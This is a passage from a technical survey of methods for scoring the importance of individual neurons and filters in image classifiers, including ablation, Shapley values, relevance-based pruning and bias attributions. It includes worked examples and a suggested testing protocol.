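Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the approach to groups of units. They took a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes and used training images to rank the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given class. They then tested the removals on separate images by measuring how well the network could tell that class apart from all the others, with chance at 50%.

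| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. So a small group of units in this layer is necessary for recognising a class and nearly sufficient for telling it apart from the others. Bau and colleagues also found that the units matching recognisable objects most closely tended to be important to many classes.

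### What networks use and what they need

Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, investigated this by adding a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of roughly 2%. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

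Classifiers therefore don't need very selective units. This is consistent with the per-class losses, because a normally trained network can rely on its bed detector even if another network could recognise bedrooms without one.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that the answer also depends on the layer and the stage of training. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs and then fell, except in the last group of layers. In the earlier groups, removing the most selective channels first always did less damage than random removal, although the damage was greater early in training. In the last group, removing selective channels did more damage than random removal throughout training. This fits the scene-classifier results, whose clearest examples come from the last convolutional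 layer.

Penalising selectivity from the start of training hurt the final network, but penalising it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that many selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network are left over from a phase of training when they were useful.

### Redundancy

As the earlier example of a saturated function showed, removing one part at a time can miss importance that several parts share. This can also distort a ranking. Suppose a logit depends on two duplicate neurons, a and b, and a third neuron, c, all with an activation of 1:

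y = 6 − 6·ReLU(1 − a − b) + 2·c

The logit is 8. Removing only one of the duplicates, a or b, changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit to 2. Removing only c lowers it to 6. Single removals therefore rank c first and give a and b scores of zero, although a and b together account for three-quarters of the logit.

Even when the logit is a plain sum, duplicates can look unimportant if the experimenter measures accuracy. Suppose we split h1 into two copies, each with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. Removing one copy lowers y from 5 to 2, and removing both lowers it to −1. If the highest rival logit is 1, the prediction changes only when both copies are removed.

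Training can encourage this kind of backup. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand this by copying the information in one unit to several others. Removing several units together can also give a different answer from removing them singly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which single removals suggested that selectivity was unhelpful, while cumulative removals suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

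One remedy is greedy ablation, which repeatedly removes the unit whose loss would most reduce the class's accuracy, given the units already removed. Zhou and colleagues found that removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. But a greedy search can still miss exact duplicates, because removing either one has no effect while the other remains.

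A small effect from a single removal is therefore hard to interpret. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed features instead of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. Suppressing one feature globally lowered the true class's logit by 0.098 on average, compared with about zero for a random feature. The paper concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and positions. That is plausible, but only removing features together could distinguish evidence spread over many features from features that don't matter much.

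### Averaging over every order of removal

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to neurons, the method removes them one by one until none are left and records how much the output falls at each step. A neuron's Shapley value is the average fall in output when it is removed, taken over all possible removal orders.

In the example above, removing a lowers the logit by 6 if b has already been removed and by 0 otherwise. Since b is removed before a in half of the orders, a has a Shapley value of 3, and so does b by the same reasoning. The value of c is 2 because removing it always lowers the logit by 2. The values add up to 8, and the duplicates now rank above c.

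For n neurons, let V(S) be the output when only the neurons in the set S remain. The value of neuron i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where S runs over every set that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of neurons in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which removing i leaves exactly S behind. The other n − |S| − 1 neurons can go before i in any order, and those in S can go after it in any order.

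In each order, the drops in output add up to the output with every neuron present minus the output with none, so the Shapley values add up to the same difference. A neuron that never changes the output gets zero, and two interchangeable neurons get equal values. If the output measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that has all four properties.

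In the small network on (1, 2), h1 gets a Shapley value of 6 and h2 gets −2, because the order of removal doesn't change either unit's effect on the logit. For parts in different layers, the order matters. Removing x1 lowers the logit by 5 if h1 is present and by 1 if h1 has already been removed, which averages 3. Removing h1 lowers it by 6 if x1 is present and by 2 if x1 has already been removed, which averages 4. These averages add up to 7, the total drop from removing both. Unlike relevance scores, Shapley values can divide one total among parts from all layers.

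The averaging also loses information. In each case below, removing both neurons lowers the output by 6.

| How a and b work together | Fall when a alone goes | Fall when b alone goes | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Each adds 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Both are necessary | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |

A Shapley value of 3 therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing that neuron alone. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that individual values can't reveal redundancy and proposes also analysing pairs of neurons.

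### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using accuracy as the output and removing filters by mean ablation. Trying every order of removal is impossible, so they used three shortcuts.

1. They average over random orders, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true value.
2. They stop following an order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and count all later effects as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break the network, so this skips more than 90% of the steps.
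3. They keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue testing only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. When no such filter remains, they have separated the top 100 from the rest.

The third shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, this shortcut needed 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988, so the shortcut lost little accuracy.

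Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy. The most valuable filters tended to be in early layers, which serve every class.

Ghorbani and Zou also calculated values for single classes, excluding filters that were important to overall accuracy. Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" cut the share of carousels the network recognised to 20%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing such class-specific filters left overall accuracy about the same.

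Researchers can also use the method to look for harmful filters, because any measure can serve as the output. A SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on this set, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9% on images they hadn't used to choose the filters. Average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

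Another experiment tested Inception against an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to images to cause mistakes. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. The repair offers little protection against an attacker who designs a new attack for the altered network.

### The multi-perturbation package

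Dixit and colleagues released a Python package for multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which also averages over random orders of removal. Its main extension is support for outputs with many values, such as all the pixels of a generated image. Each neuron gets a separate Shapley value for each output value.

They first applied it to MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer, using zero ablation. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons ten times under each of three conditions: an L1 penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, an L2 penalty on their squares, and no penalty. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the penalised networks' accuracy to chance, but the unpenalised networks still classified half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 neurons didn't affect the penalised networks and slightly lowered the accuracy of the unpenalised ones. Penalties on weights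 therefore seem to make a network rely on fewer neurons, which makes it easier to prune but more vulnerable to losing those neurons.

The experiment also compared the average size of a neuron's weights with its Shapley value. The two were almost uncorrelated in unpenalised networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, but highly correlated under the penalties, especially L1. This fits the earlier explanation of why magnitude pruning works well on networks trained with weight decay.

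Values for separate digits showed which classes share neurons. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, had strongly correlated values. The digit 9 depended on the most neurons and the digit 1 on the fewest.

Dixit and colleagues then analysed a face-generating network with 1,987 filters and grouped the filters that affected similar pixels. Removing a group responsible for teeth turned an open-mouthed smile into a closed one. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth left an unnatural dark patch around the eyes. These are individual examples, but they show that a network can sometimes produce a believable output without a part it normally uses. When it does, the size of the change understates what the missing part did.

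### Cost

Scoring each of Inception's filters by a single removal takes 17,216 evaluations. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 3,000 orders, usually stopping each within 1,500 removals, for a total of about 4.5 million evaluations on batches of 128 images. (They report 45 million, which their other figures don't support.) The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines, about as long as conductance took in their implementation. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to run 1,000 orders over just 256 parts of a large language model.

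The computation can be worthwhile when the ranking is useful enough. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, 2026) used Ghorbani and Zou's method on a ResNet-18 that learned groups of classes one after another. After each group, they froze the filters with the highest values so that later training couldn't overwrite them. Their full procedure needed about 1.24 times as much computation as the next-best method that stores no old images.

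With ImageNet split into ten groups, Vahedifar and colleagues report an accuracy of 41.30%, compared with 38.42% for that method. However, their table of computing requirements lists their own accuracy as 39.42%, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point. The methods also differ in more than their importance scores, so the gain may not be due to Shapley values. They say their main practical limitation is the computation needed to estimate the values, which grows with the width of the network.

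### Networks that never occur

The main objection to Shapley values is that they average mostly over network states that no image could produce. In the small network, if pixels can't be negative, h2 is off only when x1 is at least 1, and h1 is then always on. No image turns both neurons off, yet the Shapley calculation includes the network with both removed. This does no harm here because the logit is linear in h1 and h2, but in a deeper network, later layers would receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

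The problem is much larger in Inception. A Shapley value averages a filter's effect over every stage of removal, with equal weight, and the network stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random. About nine-tenths of the measurements in that average therefore come from broken networks, where removing one more filter has almost no effect. The ranking depends almost entirely on the first tenth, where the network is typically missing hundreds of other filters. The ranking still applies to the intact network to some extent, since removing the top 20 filters from it destroyed its accuracy.

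Ablating neurons can do damage by removing essential information or by giving later layers replacement values that disrupt them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make a network treat one image like another, or put the network in a state that no training image caused. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. If we measure damage by the squared change in the logit, the best constant for h1 is its mean, 6. For other measures and deeper layers, the best constant can be quite different from the mean.

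Li and Janson compared the methods on a small language model, GPT-2, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss only 11% as much as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. The proportions may differ in image classifiers, but the same method could show how much of Inception's collapse came from lost information.

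Ghorbani and Zou have some evidence that unfamiliar states aren't the whole explanation. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, switching off each filter half the time, so that missing filters were a normal part of training. This network withstood removals better than the original and could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm. But removing the 30 most valuable filters still destroyed its performance.

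## How the scores are tested

Nobody knows the true importance of a neuron in a trained classifier, so no test can check a score against it. Even when every weight is known, different scores can be correct for the same neuron. In the small network, on the image (4, 2), the neuron h2 correctly receives a contribution of 0, an internal influence of −1 and a conductance of +1.

Methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods for scoring inputs, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Each test below uses a measurable substitute for true importance, so a score can do well because it is accurate or because it resembles the substitute.

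### Removal curves

The most common test removes units in order of their scores and plots the logit or the accuracy as they are removed, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest. The further the lowest-first curve stays above the highest-first curve, the better the ranking. The faithfulness figures for the LRP rules come from the same test, applied to image patches instead of units.

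In the earlier example with two duplicate neurons, the logit is y = 6 − 6·ReLU(1 − a − b) + 2·c, and all three activations are 1. Shapley values rank the duplicates a and b above c, while single removals rank c first.

| Ranking | Logits, highest score first | Logits, lowest score first | Difference between the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Single removals | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 8, 8, 2, 0 | 18 − 20 = −2 |

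The single-removal scores do worse than a random ranking on removal curves, although each score correctly gives the effect of removing that neuron alone. Removal curves measure the cumulative damage as neurons are removed in ranked order.

*From What to How* (2025) ran removal curves on CLIP, a family of vision-language models, using sparse autoencoder features as units. Ordering the features randomly did worst for every model and setting, and activation was only a weak guide to their importance.

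When a test switches off selected units, switching off the same number of random units is a useful control. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) switched off the channels that supported each image's prediction in VGG16 and ResNet-50, then repeated a standard test of pixel maps on 3,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM's score fell to 39% of its original value on VGG16 and 43% on ResNet-50. When the same number of random channels were switched off, scores stayed at about 99.5% of their original value on average across methods, so the number of missing channels can't explain the drop. A stricter control would also match the random channels to the supporting ones by layer and activity, because many random channels are barely active on a given image.

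Some networks tolerate removal so well that the test can't separate good scores from bad ones. *HiLRP* (2026) found this for image regions in modern vision transformers. Masking an important region barely changed the logit, so methods that located the object accurately scored no better than methods that didn't.

### Predicting new removals

A more demanding test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, require the scores to predict what happens when a random set of components goes missing. The prediction is a constant plus the scores of the components that remain:

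predicted output = b + Σ_(i kept) w_i

The output here is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The test is the correlation between predicted and actual outputs over sets of removals not used to compute the scores.

Their own method, COAR, finds the scores by linear regression. They ran a ResNet-50 on each image 100,000 times, each time setting a random 5% of its 22,720 filters to zero, and fitted b and the w_i to the results. They did the same with 2,306 filters of a ResNet-18 and 82,944 rows of weights in a vision transformer. COAR predicted the effects of new removals better than conductance, internal influence, single removals and parameter times gradient, on all three networks and for every fraction of components removed.

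This result shows that a simple sum can predict the effects of removing many components, which is not obvious for nonlinear networks. It is much weaker evidence against the other methods, because COAR learned from 100,000 examples of the kind of removal that the test uses, while conductance describes a change from a baseline image. A COAR score for ResNet-50 describes a filter's average effect when more than 1,100 other filters are missing, which may differ from its effect in the intact network.

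### Pruning as a test

A pruning test plots a removal curve, starting with the lowest-scoring units. If the ranking is good, the network should stay accurate after losing many of its units.

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) compared z-plus relevance with weight size, gradients and a Taylor score. They removed 5% of the filters at a time and retrained after each step. With 55% of the filters removed from a ResNet-50 adapted to a set of scene photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for relevance, 80.3% for the Taylor score, 80.2% for weight size and 78.7% for gradients. The unpruned network reached 88.3%. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, with 30% of the filters removed, the accuracies for all four scores were within 0.4 points of one another and higher than the unpruned network's.

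As with ablation, retraining the network after pruning makes this a test of which filters are replaceable. Yeom and colleagues also pruned without retraining, computing the scores from ten images in each of three ImageNet classes. At the pruning levels where the gaps were widest, pruning by relevance beat pruning by weight size by 27 points on VGG-16, 48 on ResNet-18 and 30 on ResNet-50.

These comparisons mix the choice of which filters to remove within a layer with the choice of how many to remove from each layer. In the retrained networks, pruning by relevance or weight size mostly removed filters near the output, while pruning by the gradient-based scores removed more near the input. Networks with equal numbers of filters can therefore differ in size. On the scene photographs, the ResNet-50 pruned by relevance kept 13% more parameters than the one pruned by the Taylor score and needed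 23% more computation. These differences may explain part of its five-point lead.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows that two rankings can pass the same pruning test while disagreeing almost completely about which neurons are expendable. They trained networks with 3,000 hidden neurons to separate simple patterns of points in a plane, then removed a third of the neurons. Accuracy on the training data held up about equally well whether they chose the neurons by relevance or by weight size. But the first 250 neurons to be removed under each score overlapped by only 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three datasets, compared with 8.3% expected by chance. The networks had far more neurons than they needed, so there were many safe ways to prune them.

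### Newer pruning results

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) extended the test to a vision transformer in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*. They searched for the LRP rules that gave the largest area under the curve of accuracy against pruning level. The networks had to distinguish three ImageNet classes. They computed the scores from ten images per class and did not retrain the networks.

| Units removed | Tuned LRP | Yeom and colleagues' LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
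|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Transformer neurons | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Transformer attention heads | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The older LRP settings and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random removal on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. A score that works on convolutional filters can therefore fail on another kind of unit.

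The first column is partly circular, because Hatefi and colleagues chose the rules to maximise the same area that they report. But the plain epsilon rule, with no search, reached 0.83 on the transformer's neurons and 0.85 on its heads, so most of the advantage there doesn't depend on tuning. The epsilon rule gives noisy pixel maps, yet it scored higher than a set of rules known for faithful pixel maps on this transformer, which reached only 0.75 and 0.78. Tests on pixels are therefore a poor guide to scores for internal units, as the comparison of LRP rules on VGG-16 already suggested.

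Hatefi and colleagues also found it best to remove units with near-zero relevance first, before those with strongly negative relevance. Molchanov and colleagues had reached the same conclusion using the true effects of removing units.

They left out weight size because Yeom and colleagues had already found it much worse. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* included it in a test on two ImageNet classes, with 30 images of each. Weight size scored 0.36 to 0.44 on four convolutional networks, while the two existing LRP methods scored 0.70 to 0.81. One of these methods recomputes relevance after each pruning step, but this didn't reliably help. The paper suggests that when pruning damages one class, less relevance flows back from that class, so its filters fall in the ranking and are pruned next.

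The paper's remedy is the accuracy-based control mechanism described earlier, which slows pruning when class accuracy drops and tries other filters if necessary. On VGG-16, even pruning by weight size scored higher with this control (0.812) than the better LRP method did without it (0.749).

Attribution scores don't always have the advantage, either. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) removed whole layers from object detectors. In one comparison, the network pruned by attribution scores was faster but slightly less accurate than the one pruned by weight size.

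### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compares the pixel maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, while plain gradients passed. A second version of the test compared the trained network's maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

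The same check works for neurons. If the score for a neuron in the last hidden layer is just its activation, scrambling the output weights doesn't change the score, so the score can't show which class the neuron supports. The check can be used to detect this defect without removing any neurons.

However, passing the test proves little. A score based on weight size passes easily because scrambling replaces the weights, and Binder and colleagues pointed out that pure noise passes too.

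The small network illustrates their other objection, that strongly active neurons tend to stay influential after scrambling. On the image (1, 2), the activations of h1 and h2 are 3 and 2. Suppose scrambling replaces both output weights with independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Contributions are still correct scores for the scrambled network, but h1 has the larger contribution in absolute value in 63% of draws. If its activation were ten times that of h2, the figure would be 94%. The test is therefore useful for rejecting a score that doesn't change at all, but an intermediate amount of change is hard to interpret.

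### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a network or dataset in which they already know which parts are responsible. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) trained a LeNet to recognise all ten digits, then used its weights as the starting point for a second network, which learned only to tell even digits from odd ones. A control network learned the same task from random starting weights. If the second network still handled each digit separately, its "even" predictions should come from five different patterns of activity, one for each even digit.

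For each scoring method, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring neurons, grouped the images by their activations on those neurons, and measured how much uncertainty about the digit remained within a group. With five equally common digits, the uncertainty would be 2.32 bits if the groups were unrelated to the digits and 0 if each group contained a single digit. The neurons selected by NeuCEPT, the method described below, gave the lowest uncertainty with five groups. They also consistently distinguished the planted network from the control, while at some layers other methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, showed almost no difference between the two.

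The design builds a particular method into the network but doesn't determine which part of the network carries it out. Some neurons reveal the digit, but the network may not use that information to decide whether the digit is even or odd. The control is also imperfect, because a network can hardly learn to tell even digits from odd ones without learning something about the individual digits.

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* fixes the location as well, by setting the weights by hand. Its simulated network reads DNA sequences and has 32 units, each of which detects one short pattern. The units form four groups of eight:

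| Group | Pattern affects the true outcome | Network uses the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Real and used | Yes | Yes |
| Real but unused | Yes | No |
| Shortcut | No | Yes |
| Null | No | No |

The simulation drew new data 200 times in each setting. The eight units with the highest average relevance included a wrong unit almost every time, and only about half of the right ones.

But the simulation counts shortcuts as wrong, and the value of a planted answer depends on how well it matches the question that the score is meant to answer. Relevance is meant to find the units that the network uses, and it did, since an unused unit has a relevance of zero. It can't distinguish a used unit that tracks the outcome from one that doesn't. If the goal had been to explain the network's output, all eight choices would have been correct.

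Hand-built networks also tend to be simple. The output of this one is a plain sum of the units' activations, so the network can't be used to test how a score behaves when it passes through many nonlinear layers.

### Selection with a guarantee

A ranking always has a top ten, even if all the scores are noise. Statistical selection limits the number of false discoveries instead.

NeuCEPT searches for the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations contain all of the layer's information about the logit. To find this set, Vu and colleagues use a technique called knockoffs, in four steps.

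1. Create a fake copy of each neuron's activations. The copies have the same correlations with the other neurons as the originals, but add no information about the logit.
2. Measure how useful each original and each copy is for predicting the logit, and subtract to get W_j for neuron j.
3. Choose the tolerated share of false discoveries, q. For a precision of 80%, q is 0.2.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of neurons with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) is at most q. Select every neuron with W_j ≥ t.

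For a neuron that adds nothing, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are false. If 15 neurons are above the threshold and 2 are below its negative, the ratio is 3/15 = 0.2, so the method selects the 15. (Vu and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign in front of t, which would break this reasoning.)

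The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples and assumes that the joint distribution of the activations is known, though in practice it has to be estimated. The guarantee also depends heavily on the chosen precision. Vu and colleagues used 0.9 to 0.98 for LeNet, but 0.4 to 0.8 for a VGG network on CIFAR-10. At 0.4, up to 60% of the selected neurons could be false positives on average. At 0.98, the formula selects either no neurons or at least 50, and the guarantee for the full selection doesn't extend to the ten neurons that the experiments keep.

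A larger problem is how little a neuron has to do to count as a true discovery. A logit is an exact function of the activations in any layer that feeds it, so any neuron counts as one if it affects the logit at all and the other neurons don't determine its activation. In the small network, h1 and h2 both count, and so would a third neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.001. If nearly every neuron in a layer qualifies, even a random selection has high precision. The guarantee then protects only against selecting neurons that add nothing, so the selected neurons may still have very little effect on the logit.

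*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* avoids this by testing for information about the true outcome, which is noisy, instead of the network's own output. It also gives a stricter guarantee, limiting the chance of even one false discovery to a chosen level such as 5%. At that level, a group of n out of a layer's M units in the tree described earlier passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05·n/M. In the simulation, the chance of any false discovery stayed close to the 5% limit, and with at least 2,000 sequences the method found nearly all the right units in the basic setting. On a trained DNA network, it selected 112 of 352 units.

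### When the test resembles the score

Many of the tests in this field favour one score by construction.

| Test | Score with a built-in advantage |
|---|---|
| Remove one unit | Single removal, activation times gradient |
| Remove random sets of components | COAR |
| Average over every order of removal | Shapley values |
| Reset units to their values on a baseline image | Conductance, DeepLIFT |
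| Check whether units carry information about a label | NeuCEPT |

The LRP-0 result on the joint contributions of neurons in neighbouring layers was another case where the test matched the score. Good results on such a test can be useful for showing that an approximation works, but they can't show that the quantity being approximated is the right definition of importance. A result is more convincing when the test differs from the score, for example when a ranking computed with gradients predicts which class's performance drops most after removal.

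Most of these tests also share ablation's problem of producing unnatural activations. Two recent methods for vision transformers use less disruptive replacements. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) sets a feature to its median over the dataset. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) edits the image, for example by removing a zebra but keeping the rest of the scene, then copies activations from the edited image into the run on the original. Each copied activation comes from a plausible image, but the combination of activations from the two runs may still be unlike anything the network has seen.

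Conservation only requires the scores within a layer to add up to the output, so it doesn't show that the individual scores are right, though it is sometimes offered as support for them. On the image (1, 2), scores of 1 for h1, 3 for h2 and 1 for the bias term add up to the logit of 5, but the score for h2 is wrong, because removing h2 raises the logit to 7. Conservation is still useful for pruning. Yeom and colleagues could compare relevance across layers without rescaling it, while pruning by the other scores sometimes cut the network in two unless those scores were rescaled first.

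### A protocol for testing a ranking

Someone who wants to rely on a ranking of neurons or channels could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the question first. Specify the image or class, the output (a logit, a difference between logits or the accuracy) and whether the aim is to explain the network or to shrink it.
2. Compute the scores on one set of images and run every test on another. If the method has settings to tune, keep a third set for that.
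3. Scramble the weights after the scored layer. Reject the score if it doesn't change and the question is about a particular class.
4. Remove the highest-scoring units, the lowest-scoring units and random units in equal numbers. Draw the random units from the same layers, and match their average activation.
5. Include cheap rivals, at least weight size and activation times gradient, and give them the same pruning schedule.
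6. Begin with small removals, before the whole network breaks down. Remove units in groups as well as singly to catch duplicates, and record the effect on each class.
7. Repeat the removals with a second replacement value, such as the mean or an activation from an edited image. If the order of the units changes a lot, report both results.
8. Retrain only if the aim is to shrink the network, and then compare networks of equal size and computing cost.
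9. Try the method on a small network with a planted answer to the same question, including a shortcut and a pair of duplicate units.
10. Repeat everything with different images and, where possible, separately trained networks. Report the spread, and correct for the number of units tested before calling any single one important.

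## Where the bias terms go

On the image (1, 2), the pixels' gradient-times-input scores of 5 and 2 add up to 7, but the logit is 5. The three bias terms supply the missing −2:

| Bias term | Value | Gradient | Value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside h1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Inside h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every attribution method has to handle this −2 somehow, and how it does so can change whether an input appears to support a class or count against it.

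### The full-gradient identity

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the scores add up to the logit in any ReLU network if each bias term b_j gets a score of its own:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

The proof has two steps.

1. Take a ReLU network without bias terms. Multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every weighted sum by k, and ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z), so f(k·x) = k·f(x). Raising k from 1 to 1 + ε therefore raises the logit by ε·f(x). The same change raises each input by ε·x_i, so the gradients predict a rise of ε·Σ x_i·∂f/∂x_i. The two must be equal, which gives f(x) = Σ x_i·∂f/∂x_i.
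2. In a network with bias terms, treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network computes the same logit but now has no bias terms, so the first step applies. The extra input for b_j scores 1 times its gradient, which is b_j·∂f/∂b_j.

In the small network, doubling both pixels raises the logit from 5 to 12. Doubling the bias terms as well gives a logit of 10, as the first step requires.

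*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) derives the same identity layer by layer. On a given image, each ReLU multiplies its sum by 1 or 0, so the network reduces to a linear formula. For the input (1, 2), both hidden neurons are on and the formula is y = 5·x1 + x2 − 2. For (4, 2), h2 is off and the formula is y = 4·x1 + 2·x2 − 1. The constant in each formula is the total score of the bias terms.

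The sum can also start at a hidden layer. The logit then equals the sum of activation times gradient over that layer's neurons, plus the scores of all later bias terms. Grabska-Barwińska computed these sums in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle, for which the logit was 18.3. In many layers the neurons' scores added up to a negative number, so the scores of the later bias terms must have added up to more than 18.3.

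### Implicit biases

Some bias terms are easy to overlook. After training, batch normalisation applies a fixed formula to each channel's weighted sum z, with a stored mean μ, a stored standard deviation σ, and a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ·(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)·z + (β − γ·μ/σ)

The second bracket is a constant, so it acts as a bias term. With γ = 1, β = 0, μ = 3 and σ = 0.5, it equals −6, even though the learned shift β is zero. A program that collects only the learned shifts would miss it. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases and observe that in practical networks they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

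"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" extends the identity from ReLU networks to smooth nonlinearities by treating the difference between a neuron's output and its slope times its weighted sum as another implicit bias. For a sigmoid with a weighted sum of 0, the output is 0.5 and the slope times the sum is 0, so the implicit bias is 0.5. This difference changes with the input, and including it makes the scores add up to the logit by definition, which is a much weaker result than the one for ReLU networks.

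### How an input can change sign

LRP-0 treats each bias as an extra input, so its scores on (1, 2) match the identity. Some versions of LRP exclude the bias and divide a neuron's relevance only among its other inputs. At the output, h1 and h2 contribute 6 and −2, which add up to 4. These versions divide the logit of 5 in the same proportions, giving h1 a score of 7.5 and h2 a score of −2.5.

The inputs to h1 contribute 2 each, so each gets half of 7.5, or 3.75. The inputs to h2 contribute −1 and 2, which add up to 1, so x1 gets −1 times −2.5, or 2.5, and x2 gets 2 times −2.5, or −5. The final scores are 6.25 for x1 and −1.25 for x2.

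The scores still add up to 5, but x2 now appears to count against the class. This is misleading, because removing x2 lowers the logit from 5 to 3 and the logit's gradient with respect to x2 is positive. The negative score arises because the bias inside h2 supplies half of that neuron's weighted sum, so leaving it out doubles the relevance that h2 passes to each pixel.

Software packages can treat the bias differently without the user noticing. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares two packages on a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so the output is 0.75. With the alpha-beta rule at α = 1, innsight assigns the input 0.75 and innvestigate assigns it 1, probably because innvestigate includes the negative bias when it adds up the positive contributions.

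### Do LRP and gradients differ only over biases?

An informal argument holds that they do. Suppose LRP leaves the bias out of the shares. If neuron j is on, its contributions from other neurons add up to a_j − b_j, its activation minus its bias. The connection from neuron i then gets a_i·w_ij·R_j/(a_j − b_j). Writing r for a neuron's relevance divided by its activation, the rule becomes

r_i = Σ_j w_ij · r_j · a_j/(a_j − b_j)

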